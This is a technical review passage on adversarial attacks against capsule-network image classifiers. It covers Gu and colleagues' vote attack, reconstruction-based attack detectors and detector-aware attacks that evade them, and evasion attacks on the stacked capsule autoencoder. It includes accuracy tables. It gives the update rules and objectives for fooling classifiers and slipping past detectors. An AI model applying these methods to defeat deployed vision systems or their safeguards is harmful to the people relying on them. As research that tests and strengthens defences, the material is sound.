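Here cᵢⱼ is the routing weight, ûᵢⱼ is the vote of primary capsule i for class j, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between that vote and the output capsule. A vote supports the class if cos θᵢⱼ is positive and counts against it if negative. A vote at right angles to the output capsule adds nothing, however long it is. An attacker can weaken a class by lowering its weights, shortening its votes or turning them away from the output capsule.

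Gu and colleagues measured all three quantities on the CIFAR-10 test images. They sorted the votes for the true class into 100 bins by cosine and recorded the average length and weight in each bin. On clean images, most of these votes had positive cosines. After a PGD attack on the output capsules, most had cosines close to zero and so no longer counted. The votes supporting the strongest wrong class grew longer, and routing gave them more weight.

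Routing therefore strengthened a false agreement here instead of filtering it out as noise.

### How the vote attack works

The attack replaces the routed outputs with a plain average:

1. For each class j, average the votes of all N primary capsules: aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢⱼ
2. Squash the average and use the logarithm of its length as the logit: Zⱼ = log ‖squash(aⱼ)‖
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss from these logits and run FGSM, PGD or another standard attack on it.

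Every vote is a prediction about one particular output capsule, whereas most hidden units have no fixed link to a class. A vote's length is also meaningful, because dynamic routing uses length to represent presence. Routing calculates its weights from the votes, so an attacker who changes the votes also changes the weights.

In the earlier example with two primary capsules, the votes for A were (2, 0) and (2, 0), and the votes for B were (0, 2) and (0, −1), so A won. Suppose a perturbation changes the second capsule's votes to (−1, 0) for A and (0, 1.5) for B. The averages are now (0.5, 0) and (0, 1.75), which squash to lengths of 0.20 and 0.75. The attacker has not used routing, but the network's second routing round widens the gap, changing the lengths to 0.08 for A and 0.88 for B.

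Gu and colleagues tried two variants, again with PGD on CIFAR-10. Squashing each vote before averaging left the network with 4.06% accuracy, about the same as the 4.83% for the main version. Calculating a separate loss for each primary capsule's votes and averaging the losses left accuracy at 43.31%, a much weaker attack than targeting the outputs. A few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient, so the attack kept changing those votes and had little effect on the rest.

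The method would need changes for EM routing, where the votes describe only pose and a separate value represents presence. Gu and colleagues suggest attacking the presence values instead, but they tested only dynamic routing.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over five runs. The L∞ limit was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 (about 12/255) on SVHN. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had an L2 limit of 1.0. "Outputs" and "votes" refer to the two ways of attacking the capsule network.

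| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet18 | CIFAR-10: outputs | CIFAR-10: votes | SVHN: ResNet18 | SVHN: outputs | SVHN: votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.55% | 26.21% | 14.57% | 58.32% | 49.16% |
| BIM | 0.15% | 24.43% | 8.12% | 2.9% | 50.25% | 31.46% |
| MI-FGSM | 0% | 21.69% | 9.20% | 0.06% | 40.09% | 14.22% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% | 0.06% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
| DeepFool | 0.08% | 26.55% | 20.83% | 3.05% | 45.76% | 39.31% |
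| Carlini–Wagner | 0.24% | 18.91% | 6.66% | 2.16% | 44.29% | 27.94% |

Attacking the votes worked better in all twelve comparisons. The FGSM results isolate the effect of the gradient signs, because both versions start from the same image and move each pixel the same distance. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 44.55% with signs from the outputs and to 26.21% with signs from the votes. Hinton and colleagues' checks for gradient masking had not tested the signs, and the signs from the outputs were clearly not the best available in this network.

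(The SVHN figures for FGSM probably belong to a smaller limit. Their perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.71, which fits a limit of 0.031, whereas 0.047 would give about 2.6.)

The vote attack was more effective than the output attack even though its changes to the images were about the same size. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the average L2 size was 1.12 for the vote attack and 1.10 for the output attack, compared with 1.48 on ResNet18. The average pixel change was a little over half the allowed maximum on the capsule network and about four-fifths on ResNet18. This may mean that successive steps partly cancelled each other on the capsule network, even with routing left out. If so, a better optimiser could lower its accuracy further.

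Targeted attacks gave the same ranking. With a random target class, PGD on the votes succeeded on 75.35% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.68% of SVHN images, compared with 65.94% and 68.94% for PGD on the outputs. PGD succeeded on more than 99% of images against ResNet18.

Small shifts and rotations removed most of the capsule network's resistance. When Gu and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 images by up to two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, clean accuracy fell only to 86.09%. But PGD on the outputs left 5.82% accuracy instead of 17.3%, and PGD on the votes left 1.15%. This is a poor result for capsules, which are supposed to cope well with changes of pose.

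The vote attack is also faster. Gu and colleagues timed PGD at 471.81 ms per image through the outputs and 414.58 ms through the votes, a 12% reduction. The reduction is small because the attacker still has to run the convolutional layers and compute all the votes. Even through the votes, PGD took longer than on ResNet18, where it needed 324.53 ms. DeepFool's time fell more, from 607.84 ms through the outputs to 295.28 ms through the votes.

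### Images made on other networks

Gu and colleagues also tested whether PGD images made on one CIFAR-10 network fooled another. The table gives the success rates. When the source and target have the same design, the rates are lower than in the white-box tests, so the two networks were presumably trained separately.

| Images made on | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet18 | Tested on capsule network |
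|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.79% | 71.81% | 80.38% |
| ResNet18 | 93.94% | 97.26% | 97.53% |
| Capsule network, outputs | 35.64% | 37.59% | 46.43% |
| Capsule network, votes | 41.49% | 43.45% | 55.34% |

Vote-attack images transferred better than output-attack images, but images made on the convolutional networks transferred far better than either. Images made on ResNet18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time. The vote attack had full access to the capsule network but left it with 4.83% accuracy, so it fooled the network on at most 95.17% of images, which suggests gradient masking.

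Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the ResNet18 layers that the two networks share. The shared layers probably explain why the images transfer, but they do not make the capsule network more robust, since it still misclassifies the images. If the transfer test used the same limit as the main tests, the network's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most about 2.5%. Images made to attack VGG19, which does not share those layers, fooled the capsule network more often than they fooled ResNet18.

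This result may not apply to other capsule designs. In RobCaps, Marchisio and colleagues found that DeepCaps resisted adversarial images made on a ResNet-20 fairly well on CIFAR-10. DeepCaps uses capsules in most of its layers, whereas the network discussed here adds them only at the end of an ordinary convolutional network.

### Adding vote attacks to adversarial training

For adversarial training, Gu and colleagues used eight PGD steps to make the training images and 40 to test the trained networks. They trained one capsule network on attacks against its outputs and another with a loss that combined output and vote attacks.

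| Dataset | Network and training | No attack | PGD on outputs | PGD on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, output attacks | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, output and vote attacks | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 87.9% | 36.05% | – |
| SVHN | Capsules, output attacks | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN | Capsules, output and vote attacks | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

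Training on output attacks narrowed the gap between the two attacks on CIFAR-10 from 12.5 percentage points to less than 2. It also removed the capsule network's advantage over ResNet18. Under the vote attack, the capsule network was about as robust as ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and less robust on SVHN. Its clean accuracy was lower on both datasets. One would expect these results if the original advantage came mostly from masking and if adversarial training made the gradients more useful.

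On CIFAR-10, adding vote attacks to the training raised accuracy by 4.1 points under the weaker output attack but by only 0.5 under the vote attack, which is no more than the variation between runs. On SVHN, the gains were 5.7 and 4.5 points, respectively, so the improvement looks real, although clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

Gu and colleagues say that training on vote attacks alone does not work because the network can adapt its routing to get around them, but they give no numbers to support this. The routing rule is fixed, so the network would have to do this by learning votes for which routing and the plain average give different answers.

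Such votes are easy to construct. Suppose the correct class A receives the votes (6, 0) and (0, 0), and B receives (0, 3.2) twice. The average vote has length 3.0 for A and 3.2 for B, so the vote attack succeeds by its own measure. But routing assigns most of the first capsule's weight to its strong vote for A. In the second round, the totals before squashing are about 5.5 for A and 3.3 for B, so the network still classifies the image as A. The network can learn to classify images like this correctly without becoming harder to attack through its outputs. Single-step training fails in a similar way when the training attack stops producing harmful images.

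### Is routing what hides the gradient?

Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing masks the gradient. Routing is the main difference between their two networks, and the attack improves when they leave it out. They considered the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on other defences, but thought several rounds of routing would be difficult to approximate.

They also decline to call the capsule network more robust, even though it kept more accuracy than ResNet18 under every attack on the ordinarily trained networks. One reason is that a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further, as their transfer results suggest. The other is that the capsule network has more parameters. This difference is fairly small, since the voting matrices contain about 1.3 million weights (1,024 × 8 × 160) and all of ResNet18 has about 11 million, so it seems unlikely to explain much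 of the gap in accuracy.

The vote attack changes the effect of squashing as well as removing routing, which is a more serious problem for the conjecture. Let r be the length of a class's total before squashing. The logit is then log(r² / (1 + r²)), and a small proportional change in r changes the logit by 2 / (1 + r²) times that proportion. This factor is 0.2 for a confident class with r = 3 and an output length of 0.9, and 1.8 for a class with r = 1/3 and an output length of 0.1. The gradient through the outputs therefore contains much less information about how to weaken the correct class than about how to strengthen a wrong one.

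The vote attack largely avoids this imbalance. It divides the sum of the votes by 1,024, while the first round of routing gives each vote a weight of 1/10, so the averaged vectors are about 100 times shorter. At that scale, the rate is close to 2 for every class. The vote attack also turned more votes against the true class than the output attack did, which fits this explanation, so some of the masking may come from squashing.

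Other experiments cast doubt on routing as the only cause. If routing masks gradients, removing it should make attacks easier, but when Marchisio and colleagues removed routing from DeepCaps, the Carlini–Wagner attack became harder and the PGD results were mixed. *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* replaces routing with a single attention step but keeps the squashing function, and its network resisted FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack better than networks with routing. Michels and colleagues kept routing in the attacker's calculation but removed the squashing, and found no advantage for capsules on CIFAR-10. These studies used different networks and settings, so together they are suggestive at best.

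A direct test for the main source of masking would attack the same trained network in four ways, with and without the gradient through the routing weights and, in each case, with and without the final squashing. To drop the routing gradient, the attacker can run routing normally in the forward pass and treat its weights as constants in the backward pass. Unlike in the vote attack, the loss would still come from the network's real output, and the attacker would not need to approximate the routing rounds. The change that lowers accuracy most would indicate the main source of masking.

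Measuring how much of the resistance is real would also require attacks that don't use the capsule network's gradients, such as Square Attack and images transferred from several other networks. The adversarially trained networks would be the best ones to test, because the transfer results leave little resistance to explain in the ordinary network.

The closest later experiment is the RobCaps comparison of DeepCaps with and without routing, but it includes no attack that bypasses routing in a trained network. Hu and colleagues tested their 2025 design only with FGSM and BIM. A vote attack should be easy to adapt to that design, because each output capsule is a weighted sum of votes from the coarser capsules, and the finer capsules affect only the weights. In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2022), Gu takes a firmer position than the vote-attack paper, concluding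 that capsule networks are no more robust than convolutional ones and that routing can reduce robustness. But this conclusion rests mainly on tests with shifted and overlapping digits, including those by Gu, Tresp and Hu, and not on a new attack.

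## Using reconstruction to detect attacks on capsule networks

Another defence is to detect attacks that fool a capsule network. The 2017 capsule network includes a smaller network, called a decoder, that reconstructs the input from the winning output capsule. The reconstruction should closely match the input if the label is right. But if an attack makes the network label a 4 as a 9, the decoder should draw something like a 9, and the mismatch with the input reveals the attack.

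Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned this idea into a detector. The decoder receives the output capsules with every number set to 0 except those of the predicted class. Let v be this input and r(v) the drawing. The reconstruction error is the L2 distance between the drawing and the image:

d(x) = ‖r(v) − x‖₂

The detector flags the image if d(x) exceeds a threshold θ. Frosst and colleagues set θ to the 95th percentile of the error on clean validation images, so the detector should flag about 5% of new clean images from the same source. This false alarm rate is the same for any attack, because attacked images aren't used to set θ. For the same reason, θ doesn't guarantee any limit on how many attacks the detector misses. Even a 5% false alarm rate can be too high. If attackers alter one image in 1,000, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for every attacked image.

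### Attacks that ignore the detector

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compares the capsule network with two convolutional networks that have decoders and the same number of parameters. One divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and gives its decoder only the predicted class's group. The other gives its decoder the whole layer. The main measure is the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that the network misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

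On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, untargeted PGD changed the label of at least 99% of images on all three networks, and the detectors caught every successful attack. Detection evidently did not require separating the classes here. A perturbation of up to 0.3 on each of 784 pixels can have an L2 norm of up to 8.4, and a decoder that has learned to draw clean digits cannot reproduce it. The detectors also caught every misclassified digit with Gaussian noise added.

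The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations, was harder to detect. Its untargeted version had an undetected rate of 19% on the capsule network, 28% on the convolutional network with separate classes and 63% on the other convolutional network. The full results include exceptions to Qin and colleagues' statement that capsule networks always did better. Under untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, the undetected rate was 51% for capsules and 24% and 34% for the convolutional networks.

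### Attacks that account for the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector has two objectives, a wrong label and a low reconstruction error. The decoder is differentiable, so gradient-sign steps can serve both. Qin and colleagues alternate between them:

δ ← clip(δ + α·λ·sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

δ ← clip(δ − α·(1 − λ)·sign(∇d(x + δ)))

The first line raises the classification loss, and the second makes the image easier to reconstruct from the newly predicted class. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, divides the step size α between the two objectives. If both updates change a pixel in the same direction, it changes by α in total; if they change it in opposite directions, they partly cancel, or completely cancel at λ = 0.5. Qin and colleagues also tried combining the objectives into one loss for targeted attacks, but alternating between them worked better. They tuned λ for each network and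 dataset to maximize the undetected rate.

The table gives the results for targeted PGD. The first figure in each cell is the share of images the network assigned to the target class, and the second is the undetected rate.

| Dataset | Capsule network | Convolutional, separate classes | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.7% / 29.8% | 78.1% / 72.0% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
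| SVHN | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |

(For the middle network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper also gives 89.8% and 84.4%, but those figures match its entry for a different attack.)

The capsule network had the lowest undetected rate on every dataset, but not always because of the detector. On MNIST, the detector missed 66% of the successful attacks on the capsule network and 69% of those on the convolutional network with separate classes, so the capsule network's advantage came almost entirely from attacks that failed to produce the target label. It could lose this advantage if a better gradient made those attacks succeed.

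### Adding the vote attack

Gu and colleagues tested this by combining their vote attack, which bypasses routing, with an objective that keeps reconstruction error low. They ran untargeted PGD against the original capsule design on Fashion-MNIST. Each cell gives the share of images misclassified, then the undetected rate.

| Network and attack | Ignoring the detector | Accounting for the detector |
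|---|---|---|
| Capsules, outputs | 90.6% / 51.4% | 89.7% / 78.2% |
| Capsules, votes | 94.7% / 55.3% | 95.6% / 86.1% |
| Convolutional, separate classes | 97.9% / 67.9% | 96.2% / 81.2% |
| Convolutional, whole layer | 100% / 75.7% | 100% / 92.1% |

The capsule network still has the lowest undetected rate, 78.2%, when the attack targets its output capsules. Targeting the votes instead raises its rate to 86.1%, above the better convolutional network's 81.2%, so the capsule network's small advantage depends on which internal outputs the attacker targets.

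Under ordinary PGD, the two studies report similar undetected rates for the capsule network (51% and 51.4%) but very different rates for the convolutional network with separate classes (24% and 67.9%). Their settings or training must have differed, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between the two.

In the same results, the detector flagged 42% of the successful vote attacks that were not designed to evade it, but only 10% of those that were. On the other datasets, it flagged 28% of the successful vote attacks designed to evade it on MNIST and 3% on SVHN. Since the threshold flags about 5% of clean images, the detector was less likely to flag one of these attacks on SVHN than a clean image. Detection is therefore useful mainly against attackers who do not know about it, and against accidental corruption.

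### Three tests instead of one

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, built a stronger detector that flags an image if it fails any of three tests:

- The reconstruction error must be below the threshold.
- No other class's capsule may redraw the image more closely than the winning capsule does.
- The network must give the winning capsule's drawing the same label as the image.

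They added a training loss that rewards passing the third test. Without it, that test wrongly flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

The detector-aware attack lowers the reconstruction error and pushes the network to assign the reconstruction to the target class. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, its undetected rate was 28.9%. Two earlier detectors had undetected rates of 97.8% and 98.4% under attacks designed to evade them.

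However, the attack produced the target label on only 46.8% of images, so about 62% of its successes escaped detection. Ordinary PGD with 200 steps reached 49.3%, although the network had no adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not limit the size of the perturbation and should reach 100%, succeeded on 78.0%. These low success rates are signs of gradient masking. The study did not attack the votes, and its black-box attacks used images made on a retrained copy of the same capsule design. Gu and colleagues later found that adversarial images made on an ordinary convolutional network fooled their capsule network far more often than those made on another capsule network.

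Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge whether such a result is plausible. He proved that a detector that works against all attacks of size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists all attacks of size ε/2, with no increase in error rate. When the detector flags an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search can succeed because the original clean image lies within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled images. The search is too slow to use in practice, but a claim of robust detection still implies that such a classifier exists. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

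The CIFAR-10 result does not fail this check. The network misclassifies 7.4% of clean images, the false alarm rate is 5%, and 28.9% of attacks go undetected, so the total error is at most 41.3%. That implies a classifier with at least 58.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% or so that Tramèr gives for the best classifiers at the time. But this calculation assumes that no attack does better than the one tested, and the tested attack targeted only one random class per image. An accuracy of 58.7% would also be surprisingly high without adversarial training.

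### Attacks that change what people see

The defenders argue that many undetected attacks are not real failures of the network, because an attacker may have to make the image look like the target class to pass the reconstruction test. If a perturbed 3 looks like an 8 to people too, it is reasonable for the network to label it an 8. Qin and colleagues call such an attack deflected.

Frosst and colleagues had already seen this when they turned SVHN digits into zeros, and several of the results looked like zeros to people. But they used 100 steps of 0.01, and if the bound grew with the number of steps, as it did in their ordinary BIM tests, any pixel could change from black to white. In the 2019 study, many undetected attacks on the capsule network still resembled the target at a bound of 25/255. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack could turn ankle boots only into sandals or sneakers, and it turned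 shirts into T-shirts, pullovers, dresses or coats. In the first version of that paper, Qin and colleagues acknowledged that some undetected images looked nothing like the target.

For the 2020 paper, workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 1,500 SVHN images, with five people labelling each image and no time limit. The perturbation bound was 16/255. People saw the target digit in 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% of the successful black-box PGD attacks on a convolutional network.

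This is good evidence that deflection happens on SVHN, but it does not show that capsules cause it. The images made against the capsule network had passed three detectors, and some came from an attack designed to produce a convincing drawing of the target. The images made against the convolutional network came from plain PGD, with no detector to pass. A fairer comparison would give the convolutional network the same decoder, tests and attack. The SVHN capsule network also used only one round of routing, which gives every vote the same weight, so agreement between votes cannot explain the effect. White-box attacks produced fewer deflected images than black-box ones, and on CIFAR-10 the attack images did not reliably resemble the target.

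Gu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between images from vote attacks and output attacks. Some images had turned into the target digit, but large digits and digits with thin strokes were hard to change. Deflection may therefore account for part of the 86.1% undetected rate on Fashion-MNIST, but Gu and colleagues did not ask people to label the images, so we don't know how much.

Later studies found the same effect in networks without capsules. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs to look like another of nine kinds of animal. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. When the perturbation came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they chose the target animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had no such effect.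 The L2 limit was 30, which averages about 20/255 per colour value.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their adversarially trained network at the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified those images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed the correct class clearly. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Deflection in Qin and colleagues' sense therefore accounts for only about 11% of the successful attacks, and the correct class was still recognisable in 72%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that only a minority of failures on natural images at this bound would count as deflected attacks.

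### From digits to natural images

The detector works best on images that the decoder can reconstruct accurately. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background, and 16 numbers can describe it well. A photograph also contains a background that the class capsule is unlikely to encode, so even a clean photograph may have a large reconstruction error. The detection threshold must then be higher, which lets adversarial images with larger errors go undetected.

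Suppose the decoder's reconstruction differs from a clean digit by an L2 distance of 4, and the attack adds a perturbation of size 8.4 that is unrelated to this error. The total error is √(4² + 8.4²) = 9.3, which is easy to notice. If the reconstruction instead differs from a clean colour photograph by 10, and the perturbation has a size of 1.74, the maximum under a limit of 8/255, the error rises only to √(10² + 1.74²) = 10.15. That is well within the ordinary variation between photographs. Qin and colleagues also point out that two images with similar content can be far apart in L2 distance, and they doubt that it makes sense to reconstruct a whole ImageNet photograph from one class's capsule.

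The 2019 CIFAR-10 test used a deeper decoder but compared the capsule network only with other capsule designs, so it cannot show whether capsules detect attacks on photographs better than convolutional networks with similar decoders. Class information did help, since the undetected rate was lowest when the decoder used only the winning class's capsule.

Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, did make that comparison, but for visible patches covering 40% of the image. They tested a convolutional network, a capsule network with EM routing, and a modified version of the capsule network that had more flexible votes and randomly silenced capsules during training. The table gives the undetected rate for the most successful detector-aware patch.

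| Dataset | Convolutional | Capsules, EM routing | Capsules, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 2.6% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |

With the same kind of detector and attack, the convolutional network did best on both sets of digits, but the modified capsule network did best on the photographs in CIFAR-10, despite its lower clean accuracy there (76.2%, against 80.8%). These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because those attacks made small changes to every pixel instead of adding a patch.

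## Gradient-sign and saliency attacks on the stacked capsule autoencoder

Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues introduced the stacked capsule autoencoder (SCAE) in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019). Unlike the capsule networks discussed so far, it learns from unlabelled images. It finds the parts in an image and groups them into objects, and a separate step then turns the list of objects into a class label. In *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020), Dai and Xiong attacked the list of objects with a gradient-sign method, a saliency method and an optimiser.

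### Parts and objects

The first stage is a convolutional network that outputs a fixed number of part capsules, 24 for MNIST. Each part capsule contains a presence between 0 and 1, a pose of six numbers (rotation, position, scale and shear), and 16 "special features" for other information, such as colour. Each capsule also has an 11 × 11 pixel template, learned in training. To reconstruct the image, the model rotates, stretches and moves each template according to its capsule's pose, then combines the templates, giving more weight to those whose capsules have a high presence. On MNIST, the templates look like pen strokes.

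In the second stage, a set transformer reads all the parts together and outputs the object capsules, of which there are again 24 for MNIST. (A set transformer is an attention network that treats its inputs as an unordered set.) Each object capsule k has a presence aₖ and a pose, and it predicts the pose of every part. A capsule for the digit 7, for example, could predict a horizontal bar at the top of a slanted stroke, wherever the 7 is and however it leans. If qₘ is the pose that the first stage found for part m, its probability under the model is

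p(qₘ) = Σₖ wₖₘ · N(qₘ; μₖₘ, σₖₘ)

Here μₖₘ is object k's prediction for part m, N is a bell curve of width σₖₘ around that prediction, and wₖₘ is a weight proportional to aₖ·aₖₘ, where aₖₘ is the probability that object k includes part m. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the parts and makes the reconstructed image more accurate.

In earlier capsule networks, parts vote for objects and routing compares the votes. In the SCAE, objects predict parts, and ordinary encoders find the objects in one pass, a difference noted in *Learning with Capsules*. An attacker therefore has no routing to differentiate through.

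### From presences to a label

The classifier uses only the object-capsule presences, which Kosiorek and colleagues define in two ways. The prior presence of object k is aₖ multiplied by its largest aₖₘ. The posterior presence of object k for part m is aₖ·aₖₘ·N(qₘ; μₖₘ, σₖₘ), so it also depends on how well the object predicted the part. Dai and Xiong sum this over all parts to get one number per object.

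Without further constraints, the model tends to use every capsule for every image, or the same few each time. Kosiorek and colleagues prevent this with sparsity losses. With K object capsules and C classes, the losses push the presences in each image to add up to K/C, which is 2.4 for MNIST, and push each capsule to be active in about one in every C images. When they removed the loss on prior presences, accuracy on ordinary MNIST fell from 95.3% to 72.4%. They also add random noise to the presences before the final sigmoid, the function that converts them to values between 0 and 1, which pushes most presences close to 0 or 1.

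Images of the same digit activate similar capsules, so their presence vectors form tight clusters. K-means finds ten cluster centres, and a matching step assigns a digit to each cluster to minimise errors. A new image gets the label of the nearest centre. This method classified 98.7% of MNIST images correctly, but only 55.33% of SVHN images and 25.01% of CIFAR-10 images. Kosiorek and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the model's fixed templates and its inability to represent backgrounds.

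### Why presences are a convenient target

An attack can follow the gradient of the presences, which vary smoothly with the pixels. The cluster number that k-means returns has no gradient, and the SCAE has no class scores from which to compute a cross-entropy loss. The presences are also the classifier's only input, so a large enough change in them will change the label. An attack on the presences does not need the cluster centres, and its objective stays the same if the owner runs k-means again.

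An attacker who knows the centres could still attack the label directly. Let E be the vector of presences, c_y the centre of the image's current cluster and c_r another centre. The image is closer to c_r if

Σᵢ (c_yᵢ − c_rᵢ)·Eᵢ < (‖c_y‖² − ‖c_r‖²) / 2

The left side is a weighted sum of presences, so the flip condition is of the same kind as for an ordinary last layer, and an attacker could lower the sum with gradient steps. Dai and Xiong did not compare their objective with lowering this sum.

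One drawback of targeting presences is that the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, and the training noise pushes presences towards those ends. At a presence of 0.98, the sigmoid's slope is about a thirteenth of what it is at 0.5. Capsules with presences near 1 therefore contribute little to the gradient, although they are the ones the attacker most needs to switch off. Targeting the value before the sigmoid would avoid this.

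### Choosing which capsules to suppress

Dai and Xiong run the SCAE once on the clean image and put every object capsule whose presence exceeds the mean into a set S:

S = { i : Eᵢ(x) > (1/K) Σⱼ Eⱼ(x) }

The attacker then lowers the total presence of these capsules:

f(x + δ) = Σ Eᵢ(x + δ), summed over every i in S

This is the simple objective for attacking internal outputs, applied to object capsules. The attacker does not need the correct label to find S, and uses the classifier only to check whether the label has changed. If the presences in an image sum to K/C, as the sparsity loss encourages, their mean is 1/C, or 0.1 for ten classes, so the rule can include weakly active capsules as well as those near 1.

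Suppose there are four object capsules with presences 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.4625, so S contains the first two. Let the image's own cluster have its centre at (1, 1, 0, 0) and the only other cluster have its centre at (0, 0, 1, 1). For these centres, the flip condition becomes

E₁ + E₂ < E₃ + E₄

If the last two presences do not change, the label flips when the first two add up to less than 0.15. Their sum starts at 1.7, so the attacker has to reduce it by more than 90%.

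Raising the other presences would make this much easier. If E₃ and E₄ rose to 0.5 each, the first two would only have to sum to less than 1.0. The objective f does not reward raising E₃ and E₄, although a perturbation may do so by accident. If E₃ and E₄ were exactly 0, switching off both capsules in S would only produce a tie. With ten clusters, an image with every capsule off goes to the cluster whose centre is nearest the origin, so suppression alone may not change the label of an image already in that cluster.

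### Gradient-direction update

The first algorithm, gradient-direction update, takes repeated gradient-sign steps that lower f:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α·sign(∇ₓf(xₜ)))

It is closely related to BIM, as the table shows. The BIM settings are those of Kurakin and colleagues.

| | BIM | Gradient-direction update |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Original image | Original image |
| Quantity changed | Raises the classification loss | Lowers the total presence of S |
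| Step size α | 1/255, about 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Limits on each pixel | Within ε of its original value, and between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Number of steps | Enough to reach the bound, such as 10 for ε = 8/255 | 100 |
| Image returned | The last one | The misclassified one with the smallest L2 size |

The most important difference is that the gradient-direction update has no ε bound, so a hundred steps of 0.05 can take any pixel from black to white or back. The attacker instead relies on keeping the smallest successful perturbation, but the steps are more than twelve times as long as BIM's, so even the first success may overshoot the decision boundary by a wide margin.

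The gradient from the presences back to the pixels may also be incomplete. Kosiorek and colleagues block the gradient between the two stages for everything except the special features, to keep training stable. An attacker who differentiates the training code without removing this block would miss how each pixel affects the parts' poses and presences. Dai and Xiong do not mention removing it. If they left it in place, an attack using the complete gradient might have found smaller perturbations.

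### Pixel saliency to capsules

The second algorithm, pixel saliency to capsules, adapts JSMA. For each pair of pixels, the attacker adds up two sets of derivatives over the two pixels:

u = the rate at which the total presence of S rises as the pixels brighten

v = the rate at which the total presence of all other capsules rises as the pixels brighten

The pair's score is −u·v if u is positive and v is negative, and 0 otherwise. The attacker darkens both pixels of the highest-scoring pair by 0.5, which lowers the presences in S and raises those outside S.

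For example, one pixel might have u = 0.4 and v = −0.1, and another u = 0.2 and v = −0.3. Together they have u = 0.6 and v = −0.4, so their score is 0.24. If the derivatives stayed constant, darkening both pixels by 0.5 would lower the total for S by 0.3 and raise the total for the other capsules by 0.2. In the four-capsule example, both changes would move the image towards the other cluster, but the objective f includes only the decrease in the total for S.

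| | JSMA | Pixel saliency to capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to raise | Target class | Capsules outside S |
| Outputs to lower | All other classes | Capsules in S |
| Score of a pair | −α·β, if α > 0 and β < 0 | −u·v, if u > 0 and v < 0 |
| Change to the pair | Brightens both pixels, usually to white | Darkens both pixels by 0.5 |
| Pixels removed from the search | Those that reach 0 or 1 | Those that reach 0 |
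| Stops when | The target label appears, the pixel limit is reached or no pixels are left | Any wrong label appears, 200 rounds have passed or no lit pixels are left |

The two scores have the same form, but the attacks change pixel values in opposite directions. JSMA moves an image towards its target, while this attack moves it away from S. The attack is therefore closest to the non-targeted JSMA of Wiyatno and Xu, except that it darkens pixels instead of brightening them and uses S in place of the correct class.

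The 2020 text evaluates the derivatives at the original image. The journal version, *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2022), evaluates them at the current attacked image, as Papernot and colleagues do in JSMA. Derivatives from the original image would fix the ranking of pairs from the start, so the attack could not respond to the effects of its own changes.

The journal version also ranks this as the fastest of the three algorithms, because it changes only two pixels per round and stops at the first wrong label. The search over pairs is short on digits because the attack considers only lit pixels, and a digit with 150 lit pixels has 11,175 pairs. A colour traffic sign of 40 × 40 pixels has 4,800 values and up to 11.5 million pairs, so the attack may not be the fastest there.

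### The optimiser version

The third algorithm includes the size of the perturbation in the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + λ·f(x + δ) over δ, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

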